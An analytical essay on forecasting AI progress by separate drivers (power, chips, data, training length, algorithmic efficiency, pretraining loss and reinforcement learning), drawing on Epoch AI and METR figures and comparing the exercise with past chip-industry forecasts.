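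**Power.** A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be 5,000 times the size of Llama's. Epoch AI expected each watt of chip power to perform 24 times as many operations per run by 2030, with a factor of 4 from more efficient chips, 2 from 8-bit numbers and 3 from longer runs. The larger run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch AI estimated the power supply by projecting that American data centre capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that other uses would take 60 GW. That leaves 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of this and could devote 80 percent of its share to one training run, or about 8 GW. The 30 GW figure is very sensitive to the growth rates because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10 percent a year, only about 12 GW would be left for AI, and if it grew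 20 percent, about 60 GW would be left. The study's full range for one run is 2 to 45 GW.

The power estimate also depends on training time. If runs stayed at 72 days, the same run would need 17 GW, about twice the likely supply. A six-month limit would raise the requirement only from about 6 GW to 7. It would matter more for later runs, because developers could no longer reduce the power needed by training for longer.

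**Chip supply.** Epoch AI's central estimate was that by 2030 manufacturers would make enough chips, equivalent to 100 million H100s, for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Factories could make enough computing chips, since the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 needed only about 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometre capacity. The bottlenecks were packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projected that chip production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with recent growth in packaging and memory production.

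**Data.** Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. If D is the number of tokens, the number of parameters is D/20, so

training compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text. That is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations (0.3 × (5 × 10¹⁴)²). Because compute rises with the square of the data, a fourfold increase in compute needs only twice as many tokens.

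Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimate of usable data in 2030 runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, and this 50-fold range becomes a range of more than a thousandfold in compute. Much of the spread comes from images and video. Epoch AI valued an image at 22 tokens of text but considered 2 to 290 plausible. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. Producing enough synthetic data might take about as much compute as the training itself, so developers could partly substitute compute for data.

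**Delays within a training run.** A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of training data, so each batch has to wait for the one before. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers one at a time. More chips can't remove these waits. Epoch AI considers a model with 700 trillion parameters, which needs 14 quadrillion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is 233 million batches of 60 million tokens. A nine-month run then has about 0.1 seconds for each batch, and since each layer takes at least 120 microseconds, the model can have no more than about 850 layers. Such a run would take 6 × 10³¹ operations. Longer delays between servers lower this limit and larger batches raise it, but it stays far above the limits on power and chips.

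### Where the limits stand in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a 400th of the 2030 ceiling. Counting from Grok 4's release in mid-2025, the largest runs would reach that ceiling by early 2029 if their compute grew fivefold a year, or in 2031 if it grew 2.8-fold a year.

The largest sites can already support much larger training runs. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, ten times as many as Grok 4 took. In a year, it could do about 2 × 10²⁸.

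Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, one site could do 2 × 10²⁹ operations in a year-long run by late 2028, or in a 100-day run by the end of 2029. But Meta's Hyperion, the next big site in Epoch AI's account, should reach only 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million if the record kept growing at the recent pace.

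Power has not yet stopped the largest developers from expanding. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These figures cover all of the company's work, not just one training run. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*).

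**Chip supply.** Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They see signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Li and Bye (2026) name high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in production in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*.

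Manufacturers are still expanding. TSMC said in January 2026 that its AI business would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year until 2030. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) reports that by July TSMC's chief executive, CC Wei, considered that figure too low but would not give a new one. TSMC also added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for four more factories. If spending on AI chips grew 57 percent a year and performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year, new computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year. That is close to the recent rate but far below the 4.2-fold needed to replace the growth from longer training runs.

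Shipments of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, show that the number of chips and the speed of each chip can both drive growth, even over a few months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces the chips for Google, shipped 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second. The computing power shipped doubled, so the average chip must have been about 21 percent faster. On a logarithmic scale, that increase in speed accounts for about a quarter of the growth, which a count of chips would leave out.

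**Spending.** Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies, which build most of the data centres, has grown more slowly. It has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI developers' computing budgets can grow faster than that only while their share of the total keeps rising.

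Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. If this spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would pass $60 trillion a year in a little over three years, which is roughly the annual earnings of all the world's workers. In June 2026, Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need savings, loans or new investors to keep expanding.

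Spending has accounted for more than three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. It has no physical limit comparable to current leakage in a transistor. Investors could keep paying if AI earns enough, so we cannot calculate when this driver will run out. But total spending cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for another decade.

### Capacity for running models

Developers also need chips for inference, which means running their models after training. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps, need a lot of inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

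The two measures differ because the new index compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as calculation speed, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Faster memory can speed up inference even if the chip calculates no faster. Dividing the index's growth factor of 4.6 by the 2.6 for calculation speed leaves a factor of about 1.8 that calculation speed does not capture. On a logarithmic scale, that is 37 percent of the index's growth.

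A forecaster who tracked only operations per second would have badly underestimated the supply of AI agents. Supply may still fall short, since Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The 4.6-fold figure does not apply to training compute, which counts operations, but it could still affect training indirectly because developers have to run models to produce synthetic data.

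### Can algorithmic efficiency be split too?

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than the number of chips or the length of a training run, which researchers can record directly. One way to measure it is to track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019.

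For language models, researchers usually treat algorithmic efficiency as whatever growth in performance compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the part of economic growth left over after counting labour and capital. The usual assumption is

capability = A × T

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and capability is an index that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms stood still. A is then capability divided by T. Using data on hundreds of models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. (Halving the compute needed every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000, so the two published figures do not quite agree.)

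This method counts any gain it cannot otherwise explain as algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects partly overlapped. Adding estimates for improvements the team did not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

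The missing gains appeared when the team varied the size of the models. In 2017 researchers introduced the transformer, a type of network that processes all the words of a passage in parallel. Earlier language models often used LSTMs, which process words one after another. At a low level of accuracy, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern transformers, but at a higher level they needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level that the compute trend among notable models had reached by 2023:

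| Source of efficiency, at 2023 compute levels | Gain | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | **100%** |

The first two gains grow with compute and together make up 88 percent of the total. For a very small run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

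These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate is for runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones in the fit. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the total a lot. The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many small improvements. It also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, a change that one estimate equates to a tenfold increase in training compute.

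If the result is broadly right, it undermines the simple formula for effective compute, because algorithmic efficiency is then partly a function of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A stays at 100 while training compute rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000. A researcher who divides capability by compute gets 10 at first and 100 later, and so reports a tenfold improvement in algorithms although nobody has changed them.

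The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large transformers, all of the same modern design, gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. Someone who extends the trend measured against LSTMs could therefore predict years of rapid algorithmic progress that requires only more compute and no new ideas.

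If training runs stop getting longer, growth in effective compute will therefore slow more than the training-compute formula alone implies. This part of efficiency grows 63 percent a year while training compute grows about 4.1-fold, so it rises roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If compute grew only 2.8-fold a year, this part of efficiency would grow 43 percent, and effective compute would grow 4.0-fold a year instead of 6.7-fold. A forecast that kept efficiency growth at 63 percent would have put the slower rate at 4.6-fold.

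Researchers may adapt, however, if compute growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have developed methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing so fast. With slower growth, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues are less hopeful because an improvement that helps only in large runs is hard to recognise in small ones. A shortage of compute could therefore also slow the search for new algorithms.

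## Does driver-by-driver forecasting work for AI progress?

Forecasters have predicted limits on the drivers of AI progress for years, and several of those predictions can now be checked. The best-known prediction was about the supply of text.

### The forecast that text would run out

*Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of human-written text. They expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, probably before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In their 2024 revision, they dropped the pre-2026 forecast and expected datasets to match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

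The forecast changed because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages trained models at least as well as curated collections did, and that models could train on the same text several times with little loss. Both findings increased the amount of text counted as usable without adding any new text. The first forecast contained the same mistake that lithography experts made in 1980, when they treated the practice of their time as a fixed limit.

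The correction moved the date by only a few years because the driver, demand for training text, grows fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year and demand for text grows with the square root of compute, that demand grows 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a stock of text five times larger lasts two years longer.

The first deadline has passed without a visible shortage. Outsiders cannot see how much text the leading developers use, and the 2024 forecast still has six years to run, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. But there is evidence that data kept contributing to progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute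 needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The two gains hardly depended on each other. The sum of their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so forecasters can project gains from data and model design separately, at least at this scale. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one 50-millionth of the number used to train Grok 4. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for lower-quality text.

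So "data" was two drivers, the amount of text and developers' skill at selecting it. The 2022 forecast estimated when the text would run out, but developers were still getting better at selecting it. Selection has a limit too, since a fixed collection can be filtered only so well. Patel and Han write that if synthetic text cannot extend the supply, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

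### The claim that pretraining was finished

By late 2024, many people in the field thought the stall had already begun. That December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text.

Outsiders had little data to test the claim until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation:

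loss = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI tests its models on its own code. Staff considered this a good test because the code is not public and so could not have been in the training data, according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI discussion.

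The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to it. From 2022 to February 2026 the loss fell by only 0.022 a year, so the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart.

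The claim of late 2024 was thus a fairly accurate description of OpenAI for more than a year, but it was wrong about the cause. A shortage of text would have affected every developer, but Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, as METR noted in a comparison reported by Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). OpenAI also improved its loss in early 2025 with GPT-4.5, a larger model, so increasing model size still helped. From February 2026, OpenAI's loss fell faster than at any earlier time in the record.

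Raschka concludes that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring, which fits Anthropic's curve better than OpenAI's. A forecast of overall progress based on OpenAI's pretraining would have been far too low, because capabilities improved faster during the years when the loss was nearly flat.

### The total sped up in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It showed a similar break in October 2024, after which it grew 40 percent faster.

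Epoch AI's scores for a few OpenAI models show what happened while pretraining stood still:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 |

GPT-5.2 scored 26 points more than GPT-4 with about the same loss. GPT-4o and o3 make a cleaner comparison. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that their losses were roughly equal, while their capability scores were 127 and 149. These scores differ slightly from the figures above. GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger pretraining run, gained only about half as much over GPT-4o as o3 did.

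Most of o3's gain came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training. The model attempts problems, typically ones whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers used this to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss is measured before this stage, so it cannot reflect the gain.

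Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully. It took a series of past dates, fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at each date, and measured how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Three of the four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

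In this small test, splitting the trend worked better than not splitting it. But splitting could only have helped after the break, because forecasters had no data for a separate trend line for reasoning models until OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a break. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

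Part of the break in the time horizon could come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The growth rate is otherwise fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

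The acceleration also came mostly from one company, OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's page of short posts begun in 2024, breaks the ECI down by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and then took the lead, so the industry's trend became almost identical to OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025.

As with cores after 2004, another driver more than made up for the one that stalled. But chip designers already knew how to add cores. A forecaster in 2023 who listed compute, data and pretraining methods would have left out reinforcement learning on reasoning, and so could not have forecast its contribution.

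### Was reinforcement learning a one-time boost?

Once the new driver had appeared, forecasters could ask how long it would last, and in early 2026 some argued that it was a one-off. Reinforcement learning had started as a tiny part of training compute, so developers could multiply it many times over at little cost. Once it used about as much compute as pretraining, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. They expected progress to then return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, but from a higher level.

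The date follows from the same run-out calculation as for pipeline depth:

years left = ln(final share / starting share) / ln(growth of RL compute / growth of total compute)

Suppose reinforcement learning (RL) took 1 percent of training compute in September 2024 and cannot usefully take more than half, while total training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. These shares are illustrative, because developers rarely publish them.

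| Growth of RL compute per year | Years until it reaches half | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.5 | early 2029 |
| 30-fold | 2.0 | September 2026 |
| 100-fold | 1.2 | end of 2025 |

A slowdown in 2026 or 2027 requires growth of about 14-fold to 85-fold a year. The boost would still leave a lasting gain. If time horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they end up about 11 times longer than otherwise, a two-year head start.

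Without data on RL compute, the argument can only be judged by changes in capability. The public indexes do not show the slowdown so far. Techkoll reports no break in either direction in early 2026, in either the ECI or METR's own index, the MCI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR describe progress on skills relevant to AI research as rapid and increasingly hard to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

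METR investigated Anthropic's progress with access to internal data. Its main finding, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case is much weaker without unreleased models, because the public models alone could be read as one jump followed by the old rate. Readers cannot check the rest of the case because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

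Anthropic's index may also measure something different from Epoch AI's. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on hard mathematics at the top end.

One measure does point to slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures on the length of real research tasks that its models complete inside the company with 80 percent success. That length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These gaps are a strong warning against treating benchmark horizons as a measure of working ability. The growth figures are weaker evidence of a slowdown, because they cover four months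 at one company and nobody has a comparable series from 2024.

On the whole, the predicted return to the old pace had not arrived by late 2026. The argument may still have the right driver but the wrong date. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up is the same reinforcement-learning boost that OpenAI had in 2024, a year later. On this account, each company sped up only once, by about a factor of two, and the industry's trend has stayed fast because the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic.

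METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing AI research. A late boost should leave Anthropic's progress on a steady line and then fade, whereas research done by AI should make progress keep speeding up at every company with comparable models. A year of data is not enough to tell a steeper straight line from the start of a curve.

### The upward break of 2026

The clearest break in any AI driver was towards faster progress. Since February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast as before. Techkoll gives METR's range for this speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. In the nine months to November, the loss fell by about 0.12, more than in all the earlier years on record. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had not been flat before.

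The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that some of this could be a measurement problem, since there are only 13 models and a small sample of test code, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, which could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this would not explain a break two years later. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as something developers adjust.

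If the break is real, it is larger than it looks. Researchers usually describe the link between compute and loss with a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is effective compute, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants fitted to data. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate g, then

yearly fall in loss = α × g × (loss − E)

The last term shrinks as models improve, so the fall should slow if compute grows steadily. For the fall to become 7.1 times faster, g has to increase more than 7.1-fold. Effective compute was growing roughly 6.7-fold a year across the industry, which is a continuous rate of 1.9. Multiplying that rate by 7.1 implies an absurd growth of about 700,000-fold a year.

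The calculation works much better in reverse. If OpenAI's growth has been roughly normal since February 2026, its effective pretraining compute must have grown by at most about 1.3-fold a year before then. The earlier period of nearly flat growth may therefore be the unusual one.

That supports the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could use the methods and computing power that had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and does not claim to have proved it. If gw is right, the break is a rebound, and the loss should soon return to a slower decline. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, instead thinks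 that AI could help bring a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

Tracking the drivers would probably not have predicted the break, because neither training compute for leading models nor the supply of AI chips had started to grow faster before February 2026. The closest thing to a signal was the roughly ninefold rise in OpenAI's total computing capacity in the two years to the end of 2025. Combined with an almost flat loss, that rise would have suggested that OpenAI had a lot of unused room for pretraining. But OpenAI didn't publish its loss until nine months after the break, and it also used the same capacity for serving customers and reinforcement learning.

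The failed scale-ups were widely known, according to gw, so a well-informed forecaster could have expected some rebound. The forecaster would have had to ask whether pretraining had stalled because of a limit that debugging can't remove, as with transistor leakage, or because of engineering trouble that could be fixed. A forecaster who looked only at growth rates could not have told the two apart.

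### Why capability did not jump with the loss

The loss broke upwards, but the public capability indexes did not. METR's researchers have proposed a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises, in a note that has had less review than METR's reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning through a problem over thousands of tokens. Benchmarks reward both abilities. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time, so the loss can change without a matching change in benchmark scores.

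If this is right, the ECI resembles processor performance, in which one driver stalled and another took over. Better use of long outputs would have produced the growth from 2024 to 2025, while pretraining stalled. In 2026 pretraining picked up, so for the total to stay on the same trend line, gains from longer outputs must have slowed. That slowdown would match the prediction from the one-time-boost argument about reinforcement learning, but it would not show in the total because the recovery in pretraining offset it.

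Another possibility is that predicting OpenAI's code slightly better does not matter much for benchmark scores. To decide between these explanations, we would need to measure the second driver separately, for instance by testing each model at several fixed output lengths.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

In AI, training time, number formats and the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning behave much like pipeline depth. Each has a measurable stock, and the run-out formula gives a rough range of dates for when each will be exhausted. The method therefore works well for forecasting AI inputs. The formula for training compute is an exact identity, like the one for processor performance, and factories and power stations take years to build regardless of what developers discover.

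Forecasting gets harder at the later step from compute to capability. Compute predicts loss only through a fitted curve whose constants change when methods change, and no such curve links loss to capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki argues that loss is a good measure because most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, but o3 shows that capability can change a lot while loss stays the same.

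Chip forecasters had a formula for power, although the 2001 roadmap did not apply it to clock speed. There is no such formula for AI capability, so a forecaster can show that growth in training compute must slow and still not know whether capability growth will slow too.

Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to forecast this way, because researchers measure it as the progress left over after counting other drivers. It therefore has no known stock, and a forecaster cannot calculate when it will run out. It may also depend on compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters less than it seems, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and their compute changes little in that time. In Davidson's invented example, a method saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations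 and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵, so scale alone raises the gain 3.6-fold over that range. If compute grows fivefold a year and the effect is spread evenly, scale adds only about 5 percent in three months. The dependence on compute is therefore a bigger problem for long historical series, which are what outside forecasters have.

AI also speeds up its own development, which has no close parallel in the chip forecasts. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is of similar quality, this implies, under standard economic assumptions, that AI more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

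More productive researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. With compute fixed, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. But a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy more compute for them, and if both inputs double, the rate of progress doubles too. METR attributes 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra compute.

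The two figures differ partly because the drivers are linked. If AI help was the reason for buying the compute, some of what the compute achieved should be attributed to AI help. For a forecaster, the link matters more than the attribution because errors in the separate forecasts will be in the same direction. A model that is better than expected raises labour, research compute and probably revenue at once, so multiplying the forecasts as if they were independent would give a range that is much too narrow.

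Budgets add to this because they can change within a year, as Anthropic's did. They can also fall, or companies can agree to slow down. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The resulting break would come from a decision, so no run-out calculation could predict its date. Kaplan's objection to relying on loss for such limits involves substitution. According to Lorica, a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways to train. Capability could then keep rising even after the loss curve flattened as agreed.
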